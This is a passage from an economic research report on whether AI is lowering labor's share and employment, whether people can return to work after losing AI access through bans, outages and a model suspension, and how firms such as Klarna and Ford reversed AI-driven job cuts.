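| Percent change | 2024 | 2025 | Year to second quarter of 2026 |
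|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and benefits | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Output prices | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Implied change in labor share | +0.4 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

The implied changes are percentages of labor's share, not percentage points. The share held steady in 2024, even though productivity grew fastest that year. It fell in the year to mid-2026 because prices rose faster and pay rose more slowly, while productivity growth was much the same as in 2025. If AI had replaced enough workers to cause the fall, productivity should have grown faster. But AI may still have contributed by weakening workers' position in pay negotiations.

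Revisions have also made the recent drop look smaller. Labor's share fell by about 2.4 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 in the September data, but by 0.9 percent in the November data for nonfarm businesses, published in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

### Three causes and how to separate them

Economists had several explanations for the long decline in labor's share before ChatGPT existed. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among them. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) adds automation and changes in how business income is recorded. If these older causes are still responsible, labor's share should be falling at roughly its earlier pace in many industries, including those that barely use AI.

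The AI build-out is a second possible cause, and it requires no job losses. Chipmakers and data centers pay out little of their income as wages, so labor's share of total income falls when they grow faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose such industries produce 5 percent of output with a labor share of 30 percent, and the rest of the economy has a labor share of 55 percent. The overall share is 53.75 percent. If the first group grows to 10 percent of output, the overall share drops to 52.5 percent, even though the labor share within each group stays the same.

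The third possible cause is that firms are replacing workers with AI. In that case, labor's share should fall within the industries that use AI, such as insurance and software, and it should fall most where firms have delegated the most work. Hours should also shrink relative to output in those industries. A standard calculation separates this from the effect of the build-out. If industry $i$ has a labor share $s_i$ and produces a fraction $\omega_i$ of output, then

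$$\Delta s = \sum_i \bar{s}_i\,\Delta\omega_i + \sum_i \bar{\omega}_i\,\Delta s_i,$$

where bars mark averages of the earlier and later values. The first sum is the effect of a changing mix of industries, and the second is the effect of changes within them. A large second term would not prove replacement, since a price surge can also raise profits within an industry. The test would be whether the within-industry falls track AI use.

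It is unclear whether anyone has published this decomposition for the years since 2022. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates allow a rough guess at one part. AI's share of US GDP rose by about 0.65 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, and almost none of that income is wages. If workers would have received half of the income this growth displaced, it lowered labor's share by about a third of a percentage point. This guess leaves out the profits of companies that supply the AI build-out, so the full effect could be larger.

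AI chips lose their value within a few years, and gross domestic income includes this depreciation. Heavy spending on chips can therefore lower labor's share of gross income even if investors earn nothing from it. Measuring income after depreciation would remove this effect.

### Falling share, rising pay

Workers' share of income can fall even as their pay rises. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, explains that the outcome depends on how easily firms can substitute machines for people. The simplest growth models assume that labor's share is constant, so they cannot represent a decline.

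*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows how the two can separate. In its model, AI and human labor together do the work, and ordinary capital such as buildings receives a share $\alpha$ of income. If AI receives a share $s_a$ of what remains, labor's share is

$$s_L = (1-\alpha)(1-s_a).$$

The parameter $\sigma$ measures how easily AI substitutes for people. When $\sigma$ is above 1, more AI raises $s_a$, so labor's share falls. But more AI also raises total output, and wages keep rising as long as $\sigma$ is below $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is ordinary capital's share of income. If that share is a third, wages rise and labor's share falls for any $\sigma$ between 1 and 3. This fits the scenario's forecast that wages rise first. Because wages can rise while labor's share falls, a falling share is weak evidence about whether workers are worse off.

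### Employment and pay

The most informative economy-wide studies come from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and between workers whose employers had different AI policies. It found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, and their pay rose by only a small fraction of that gain.

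*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) updated the work in March. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives by then, but the paper again found no effect on earnings or hours. An updated summary of the Danish results rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including for heavy users, early-career jobs and workplaces that invested a lot in AI. People who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations, but too few did so to change average earnings.

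This is strong evidence against large early effects on users, but comparing users with non-users can't show whether AI lowered pay for both groups. The studies also measure pay and hours but not profits, so they would show no effect at a workplace that produced 3 percent more with the same staff on the same pay, even though labor's share of its income would have fallen.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports something close to that pattern. Edlich and Slok, who work at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to measure each occupation's exposure to AI. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

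The details make that conclusion doubtful. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners, who are generally more exposed to AI, had no significant decline. Low-paid Americans also got unusually large raises after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be the end of that boom. Edlich and Slok put the lost income at $28 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of US GDP. Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to explain much of the fall in labor's share.

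Studies of unemployment also find little change. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though it found hints of slower hiring among the young. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used US household survey data for June to August 2026, because this might be the first summer with enough AI use to matter. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

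By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent for graduates with the most AI-exposed majors. The two results are compatible because the losses concern only some majors, and a graduate who takes a job in a lower-paying sector loses income without becoming unemployed. Along with the shortfall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, these results suggest that any damage so far is concentrated among beginners, who are too few to change national totals much.

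Displacement is also visible in some online freelance markets, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. Clients in these markets buy one task at a time and can stop at any time, whereas an employer who automates the same task still has to decide what to do with the rest of the person's job.

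Studies that compare occupations have the same weakness as the hiring studies, because AI-exposed jobs differ from other jobs in ways other than exposure. Besides remote work and pandemic over-hiring, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists dependence on immigrants and exposure to tariffs as possible explanations. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, found that even within exposed occupations, men's employment had grown faster than women's, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

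### Output per hour

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the economy should be producing much more per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 percent, later revised to 2.4 percent, compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.3 percent a year, clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle.

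Some of that improvement has little to do with AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes the gains as a recovery from 2022, when firms hired so many people that output per hour fell.

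A modest AI effect would be hard to see in these data. About 41 percent of US workers used generative AI in late 2025. If each of them saved 3 percent of their time, as in Denmark, and used that time to produce more, output per hour would be about 1.2 percent higher. Spread over three years, that would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, while quarterly growth in 2025 ranged from about −1 to 5 percent at an annual rate.

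Productivity grew at an unusually high annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked did not change. The early stages of AI replacing workers might look like this, but it is only one quarter, and hours can also stagnate because fewer people are available to work. Several more quarters like it, with the gains concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would be much better evidence.

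### Layoffs blamed on AI

The reason a company gives for layoffs may not be the real one, so employers' own counts of AI layoffs may be a less direct measure than they seem. "We are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people" or "sales are down." Even an honest announcement can mean several things. AI may already be doing the work, which is replacement. Managers may expect AI to do the work next year, which is closer to anticipatory disinvestment. Or the company may be cutting payroll to pay for data centers, which is a budget decision and doesn't show whether AI can do the jobs.

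The counts can also be too low. A firm that stops replacing people who leave never announces a layoff, and the hiring studies suggest that most of the adjustment has happened this way. Some companies may also avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff. Since the counts could be too high or too low, they can't be treated as a minimum or a maximum. For scale, US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

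Administrative records are not shaped by public relations. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss. A claim is good evidence that someone lost a job, but researchers must infer whether AI was the cause. Claims also miss most new graduates who never find a first job, because people generally need recent earnings to qualify.

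### Income and control

A falling labor share with little measured displacement is compatible with relative disempowerment. At present, however, the income that stops going to workers goes mostly to shareholders, lenders and landlords, who are people or institutions that people own, rather than to AI systems. Workers losing influence to owners may be a serious political problem, but it differs from humans losing influence altogether. This distinction is one reason Kulveit and colleagues want to measure AI's share of GDP separately from both labor and capital.

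Labor's share could also stay high even if human influence disappeared. If an insurer kept all its claims handlers on full pay and they approved whatever an AI model recommended, its labor share would not change.

The lack of displacement is evidence against any claim that AI has already made most workers dispensable. It is weaker evidence against the longer-term hypothesis, because most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

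A falling labor share does not by itself show a ratchet, because labor's position might recover if the conditions that weakened it went away. The share has been falling for 25 years, so it might well have kept falling without AI. A more useful test would compare industries where AI became more expensive or less useful with similar industries where it did not. If firms in the first group rehired and labor's share recovered, adoption there was reversible. If the share stayed down because the firms could no longer find or train people to do the work, that would be evidence of a ratchet.

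## What happens to work when AI access is lost

A ban, an outage or a suspension can take AI away from people who had not planned to give it up, which makes these events the closest thing to a direct test of whether people can go back to working without it. In the cases studied, some people produced less, some postponed their work, and many found another way to reach an AI system. There is little evidence that anyone did worse than if they had never used AI, mainly because few studies made that comparison.

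### Choosing the baseline

People depend on AI if, when they lose it, their output falls below what it was before they adopted it, or below that of similar people who never adopted it. A smaller drop shows only that AI was helping.

Comparing workers who lose AI access with their own earlier work can give a different answer from comparing them with colleagues who never had AI. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) report that customer support agents at one operation resolved about 1.75 issues an hour without AI when they started and about 2.6 after ten months. Agents who had an AI assistant from the start reached about 3.4 within five months. Suppose one of these agents loses the assistant after ten months and drops to 2.0, which is faster than in their first week but slower than colleagues who learned the job without AI. Beginners would have improved anyway, so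 colleagues are the better baseline for them. For people with years of experience, their own earlier work is usually an adequate baseline.

Short outages are also hard to interpret because it can make sense to wait. If a task takes $u$ hours by hand and $a$ hours with AI, and the outage will last another $d$ hours, a person who waits finishes sooner whenever

$$d + a < u.$$

If a task takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, waiting out any outage shorter than four hours is faster than working by hand, even for someone whose unaided skill hasn't declined. A programmer who takes the afternoon off during an outage may therefore have lost no ability, so work that can't wait is a better test of whether skills have declined.

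*Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a prediction about who should suffer most. In its model, a person's output when AI fails is

$$y = k\,\tilde{G} - \kappa z b.$$

Here $k$ is the person's unaided capacity, $\tilde{G}$ is the boost from whatever AI help remains, and $z$ is the severity of the failure. The term $b$ rises with how much checking and reasoning the person has handed to AI, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the resulting loss. Two people who produce the same amount with AI could therefore lose very different amounts of output without it. To test this, researchers would have to sort workers by how they used AI before an outage, which the studies of real outages have not done.

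### Support agents during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents, about 1,300 of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 percent on average, and by up to 35 percent among the least experienced or least productive fifth. Occasionally it went down unexpectedly, and the agents had to reply without it because customers expected an immediate answer. During these outages, they still outperformed agents who had never used it.

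This is the clearest evidence on dependence from a real workplace, and it favors reversible diffusion. The agents had apparently learned answers from the suggestions and remembered them.

The agents also worked under good conditions for learning, because they had to decide each time whether to use, change or reject a suggestion. An AI system that handled whole conversations would not require those decisions. The result may hide differences between agents. The most productive fifth gained almost nothing from the assistant, so a small loss of skill among them would barely affect the average.

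### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban four weeks later. ChatGPT was four months old, so nobody had relied on it for long. Two research teams used public GitHub activity to measure the ban's effect on software developers.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Their total activity did not change, and Italians without a listed organization showed no effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers probably lost time looking for ways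 around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 users and found no significant change in overall output during the first four working days of the ban. Italians closed about a third fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), though few people close any on a given day. Users with newer accounts became about 8 percent more likely to produce something. ChatGPT may have been slowing these users down, since early versions made many programming mistakes, or it may have distracted them.

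*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all of Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four weeks after it. Italian developers' output, measured by new projects, commits and pull requests, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterward. Output fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

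The two teams disagree about beginners. The length of their studies does not fully explain why, because Bonabi and colleagues found an overall fall of about 8 percent in the first week. But the teams defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which covered about half of their sample and included people with six years on the site. The teams also compared Italy with different sets of countries.

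Neither team's results show dependence. The baseline in *Beyond Code* begins in February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for two months, so a drop below that baseline means that ChatGPT had been helping. To detect dependence, researchers would have to compare output during the ban with output before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The shortfall was about 8 percent in the first week of the ban, then 3, 1 and 7 percent, and only the first figure was clearly different from zero. These weekly figures are a rough measure of recovery, but the shortfall should have shrunk steadily if developers had lost some skill and were relearning it. Bonabi and colleagues write that beginners had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance, and an inability to work without ChatGPT can't explain it, because the beginners had ChatGPT back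 by then.

Many Italians tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, an index of Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about half of its full range. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides users' locations, rose by roughly 10 percent over the week. Successful workarounds would make the measured effects of the ban smaller than the true effects of losing access. But Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at the first week, before most people were likely to have set up a VPN.

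They also checked whether developers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban did not cover. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects written in languages that Copilot supported and by 8.5 percent in projects written in other languages. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not clear evidence that many developers switched.

The workarounds fit the prediction that people who depend on AI will look for another way to get it, but a VPN takes only minutes to set up, and people will do that for a tool that is merely convenient.

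### Developers who refused to work without AI

Some developers have turned down paid work because they might have had to do it without AI. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to repeat an experiment on programming speed. In early 2025, it had found that AI made experienced open-source developers take 19 percent longer to finish tasks. In the new experiment, which began in August 2025, 57 developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one.

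METR had found it harder to recruit developers. A growing share said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, though METR does not say how large that share was. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned this way.

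METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The pay cut could matter a lot. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If this developer values an hour of their time at $100, the extra 18 hours would leave them $900 better off at the old rate and $900 worse off at the new one. They would then accept the task before the pay cut and refuse it afterward, without having lost any skill.

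Refusal may therefore show only a preference. Another developer compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. People who take taxis everywhere can usually still walk, but if they haven't walked far for years, they may be less fit than they think. Their refusal to walk doesn't show whether they have lost fitness.

The speed estimates are similarly ambiguous. For the ten developers who took part in both experiments, the new estimate is that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent, though the uncertainty range includes a small slowdown. METR thinks the tools have probably improved. But the experiment compares time with AI to time without it, so AI would also look more helpful if the developers had become slower at working without it.

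METR has published the data from both experiments, so someone could compare how long the ten people who took part in both spent on tasks without AI. The comparison would be rough, because the tasks differed and developers withheld some, but it would measure ability more directly than refusals do.

### Four days without language models

In a small study from South Korea, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users of language models agreed to avoid them for four working days, keep a diary and then give an interview. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

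Tasks took longer than participants had expected. Some abandoned tasks or postponed them until the study ended, and the English teacher adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor, decided during the study that they did not have to be perfect. Ordinary web searches had come to feel like hard work. Asking a colleague felt like an imposition, though some who did ask got better help than they usually got from AI.

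Losing access also had benefits. Participants understood their work more clearly when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt more strongly that it was their own. Several noticed that they had been handing over to AI tasks central to their profession.

All ten said that language models had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug." One undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Since she had never learned to code alone, she had no such skill to lose or fall back on.

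Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as a result of people adapting their routines to AI rather than losing skill. They can't establish this because they didn't measure how well participants worked before using AI. They also selected people who scored high on a dependence questionnaire, so the reactions are probably stronger than those of typical users. The study is most useful for showing how people cope without AI. Most of the participants' responses, such as postponing a task or accepting rougher work, would look like lost productivity in a firm's records even if their skills were intact.

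Stories about outages also call for caution. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, and news reports described office workers who were stuck without it. These reports are anecdotes, as are social media posts by people who say they got nothing done. The posts probably overrepresent people who stopped working, because those who carried on had little reason to post about it.

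### The Claude Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it cut off access for every customer because of a US export control directive, and it did not restore access until July 1. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in those three days and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5.

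Losing Fable 5 made little difference to the developers' output. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 during its suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Their pull requests were 1.4 percentage points more likely to be merged within a week when they had access to the model, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 4.3 points.

Most developers who credited Claude in their pull requests had switched to another model. In the three days after the release, 82.3 percent of the pull requests that credited Claude named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent named Fable 5 and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. The episode therefore tested dependence on one model rather than on AI in general, and the replacement was nearly as good. Opus 4.8 solved 69 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, compared with 80 percent for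 Fable 5.

Hua's data include the weeks before Fable 5 existed, which are the right baseline for that narrower question. Developers' pull requests did no worse during the suspension than in those weeks. But three days is far too short for anyone to become dependent on a model.

The measure of output is also weak. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95 percent themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer was satisfied with the work. Only 84 of the 253 developers active during the suspension opened any pull request that credited Claude. The rest may have used another company's agent, left out the credit or written the code by hand, so the data can't show how many went back to working without AI.

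Easy switching between models has mixed implications for gradual disempowerment. It protects people from depending on a single AI company, but it also means that when a firm loses a supplier, the work may move to another model rather than back to people. A firm could be free to leave any of its AI suppliers and still be unable to do without AI.

### Outages and postponed releases

AI services fail often, but usually briefly. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of failures at 17 companies that develop AI models. Between January 2025 and October 2026, it lists 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. They total about 2,587 hours, an average of 3.6 hours each. Anthropic had 303 of these disruptions and OpenAI had 175. The count excludes longer disruptions, and a listed failure may have affected only part of a company's service.

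The registry does not show what people did during these failures, so Wu combined it with records of programs that trade automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain. These records show when a developer releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

| Day after an eight-hour failure at Anthropic or OpenAI began | Developers' accounts releasing a new trading program, relative to normal |
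|---|---|
| Same day | 0.67 |
| One day later | 0.82 |
| Two days later | 0.66 |
| Three days later | 1.23 |

Over the four days, releases by this measure were about 15 percent below normal. Developers seem to have waited and then caught up on part of the work, though the rise on the last day could be chance. The same accounts released other kinds of programs at roughly their usual rate, so a general internet problem was probably not the cause. The pattern was similar but weaker on Base, a second blockchain, where about 12 percent fewer developers released trading programs two days after a failure.

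The result is good evidence that AI had become part of how these developers work, but not that they could no longer write the programs alone. Wu compared their output while the service was down with their normal output, which already included help from AI, and a developer who expects service to return by evening has good reason to wait. Wu also could not see which developers used AI or whether they switched to another service.

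An outage interrupted the writing of new software, but programs already in operation kept trading as usual. They have to act within milliseconds and a language model takes seconds to respond, so they do not use one while trading. Many offices may similarly use an AI system to write spreadsheet formulas but not to calculate the totals. In such an office, an outage would cause trouble when something needed changing.

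### Higher prices and usage limits

A price rise could be a better test than an outage, because people can't just wait it out. There is little evidence from price rises, partly because prices have mostly fallen.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who pay for ChatGPT what they would do if the price went up by 25 percent. About 44 percent said they would keep their plan, 22 percent would choose a cheaper one, 20 percent would switch to a competitor and 14 percent would stop using AI altogether. Most therefore expected to keep using AI, but the last group is only ten people, and people often don't do what they say they would in surveys. The survey also lacks the most useful comparison, between subscribers and similar people who had never subscribed. If the subscribers had become dependent, they should be willing to pay more.

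Studies of actual use more often compare different tasks or models than track the same customer through a price rise. Anthropic (2025) found that, among otherwise similar tasks, business customers used its models 0.29 percent less for tasks that cost 1 percent more. If the same relationship held for a price rise, tripling the price would reduce use by about 27 percent. But Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary, and cheap tasks may differ from expensive ones in ways it could not measure.

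*State of AI* (2026), which studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, also found that overall demand responds little to price. Businesses with critical tasks used expensive models heavily, while hobbyists and developers of routine software looked for cheap ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tried to isolate how price affects the amount of text processed per request. A higher price went with slightly less text or slightly more, depending on the statistical method.

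Even solid evidence that customers ignore price rises would not establish a ratchet, since they may simply find AI worth the higher price.

Under a ratchet, a price rise would reduce AI use by less than an equal price cut had increased it. Suppose a firm gives AI 100 tasks a month, then raises that to 150 when the price halves. If the price returns to its old level and the AI has not improved, reversible diffusion predicts about 100 tasks again, while a ratchet predicts well above 100. None of these studies compares price cuts and price rises in this way.

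Usage limits are even less well studied. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7. In the first two weeks of July, people who had used Fable 5 before named it in only 26.9 percent of their pull requests that credited Claude. The limit may have discouraged them, but they may also have switched to a new Claude model released on June 30 or found that they had managed well enough without Fable 5. Wu found no burst of software releases around six announcements about AI access and quotas in 2026, although very few of the days had a usable comparison.

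### Short losses after short use

The first test for a ratchet is whether returning to work without AI gets harder the longer people have used it. The episodes provide little evidence on this because most people had not used the tool for long, or nobody recorded how long they had.

| Episode | Use before the loss | Length of the loss | Baseline that could reveal dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Up to several months | Occasional outages | Agents who never had AI |
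| Italy's ban | Four months at most | Four weeks | None |
| Korean diary study | Not reported | Four days | None |
| Fable 5 suspension | Three days | 19 days | The same developers before the release |
| Ethereum developers | Unknown | Up to 24 hours | None |

Only the study of support agents covers months of use and has a suitable baseline, and its agents did better than people without months of use. According to Wu, the published version of that study found that agents kept their faster pace after several months with the assistant. This is the opposite of what a ratchet would produce in the first test, at least for a tool that leaves the person in charge of each reply. No study measured how long people took to return to their earlier unaided level.

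The second test is whether people keep using AI when it becomes more expensive, worse or unavailable. Italians looked for VPNs, Fable 5 users moved to another model, Ethereum developers appear to have waited, and some of METR's developers turned down paid work. These results fit a ratchet quite well, but people with undiminished skills would have done the same as long as AI was still worth more than their original unaided work. None of these studies rules that out.

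A year-long loss of access would be much more informative, because firms could not put off the work until it ended. They would have to retrain their staff, hire people who still had the skills, or give up some of what they had been producing. Comparing the time and money this took with what the same work took before AI would directly measure how reversible their adoption had been.

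## Employers that reversed AI-driven job cuts

Some employers have restored human work that they had cut or replaced because of AI. These reversals show that the firms could still find people to do the work, which an outage of a few hours can't show. But the best-known reversals are less complete than the headlines suggest. Klarna kept giving its chatbot more work, Ford may never have cut the jobs because of AI, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a cut of only 45 jobs. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often firms reverse such cuts.

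### Klarna's human agents

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, said in 2024 that its AI chatbot was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed an average of 3,000 agents, who worked for outside contractors, and now needed a little more than 2,000. Klarna had also laid off about 800 of its own employees in 2022, but he said those layoffs were unrelated to AI and included no service agents.

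A little over a year later, in May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and that customers should always be able to reach a person. News reports treated this as a retreat from AI. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the new recruitment scheme initially had only two freelance agents, and that Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left.

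Klarna and outside observers disagree about what went wrong. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the chatbot could not handle complicated questions. Klarna reported that satisfaction had not dropped and that customers rated the chatbot about as highly as human agents. Both accounts could be accurate. The chatbot handled two-thirds of inquiries, many of them as simple as whether a payment had gone through, while human agents handled more of the disputes. Similar ratings on such different questions don't show that the chatbot would do as well as human agents on the hard ones.

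According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped that the new agents would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still hired through contractors. They were not meant to take work back from the chatbot, so the plan would change who employs the human agents without necessarily increasing their number. A Klarna spokesperson quoted in Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* called the scheme a small test and denied that it signaled a reversal.

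By November 2025, Klarna's chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up 22 percent from 700 at the start of the year. Klarna's active users had grown by 32 percent over twelve months, so the chatbot may not have been handling a larger share of inquiries. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million, but fell by about 10 percent per active user. Adding human agents had therefore not made service noticeably more expensive per user, although this spending covers more than customer service.

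In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service in which AI answers easy questions and human contact is a "VIP experience". Some of the human agents are Klarna customers who work part-time. Mitchell (2026), in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, reports that Siemiatkowski also expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from just over 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company would not replace people who left. Klarna (2026) reported that its headcount had fallen 49 percent since late 2022, while its revenue doubled. In November 2026, the company told Fortune that it was directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled people for customer service.

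Klarna restored a guarantee that customers can reach a person and added some human agents. It has not published how many it now has in total, and nothing it has announced suggests that the work of the original 700 went back to people.

### Ford's engineers and Commonwealth Bank's service staff

Ford announced in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. The fullest account, SmarterArticles' blog post *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), reports that the hiring and promotions took about three years and that many of the engineers were former employees. Their job was to find likely points of failure before a part reached the factory floor. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly assumed that giving AI the design requirements would produce good results.

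*'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) dates all the hiring to June. The longer period is more plausible, since Ford said in June that it had already hired or promoted the engineers, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026). If Ford began rebuilding its team around mid-2023, the disappointing automated quality systems were probably in place before many manufacturers used language models for this kind of work. Ford may have used other forms of AI, such as image recognition.

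It is also unclear what Ford had cut. Neither Bussewitz nor SmarterArticles reports that it dismissed these engineers because of AI. Some already worked at Ford and were promoted, and the former employees may have retired or left for other jobs. The case is good evidence that a large company can rebuild human expertise after relying too much on automation, but weak evidence about reversing AI layoffs. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the change had helped cut warranty and recall costs by "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even if other quality work contributed to that saving, the change seems to have paid for itself. Ford still uses AI for quality control and credits its gains to the combination of AI and experienced engineers.

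Commonwealth Bank made a much smaller reversal in 2025, when it dropped a decision to replace 45 customer service jobs with AI and called the decision an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). Information Age does not explain what went wrong, how long the bank took to reverse the decision or how much AI it kept using, so the case is weak evidence about how hard such decisions are to reverse.

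Information Age also lists IBM among the companies that rehired people after AI-driven job cuts, but it gives no source for the claim and no number of people rehired.

### One in five American workers?

The most widely reported survey comes from SHL, which sells tests for job applicants and employees. In June and July 2026, it had a research firm question 2,036 employed adults online, about half in the US and half in the UK. It published the results in October. Of the US respondents, 19.1 percent said their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, as did 13 percent of the UK respondents.

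The American figure is almost certainly far too high. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19.1 percent of them would be roughly 31 million people. US employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people for all reasons in March 2026, according to James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. At that rate, reaching 31 million would take more than 16 months, even if AI caused every dismissal and every employer then asked the person back.

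Employers' announcements are even harder to reconcile with SHL's figure. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. These counts miss many cuts, but even if they missed nine out of ten, the total for both years would be under 1.8 million. James and Pendell also found that only 1 percent of people out of work because of a layoff in early 2026 named AI or automation as the main cause, though some of the others may not have known that AI influenced the decision.

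Respondents might have read the question loosely, which could explain much of the excess. An employee whose team tried a chatbot for a month and then gave the task back to its staff could reasonably answer yes. Careless answers also matter more when the experience is rare, because a few people who click "yes" to everything can outnumber those with a real case. The survey also recorded invitations to return, not completed returns, as SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) points out, although Canadian HR Reporter's *Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?* (2026) gives SHL's definition as replaced employees going back to the same job.

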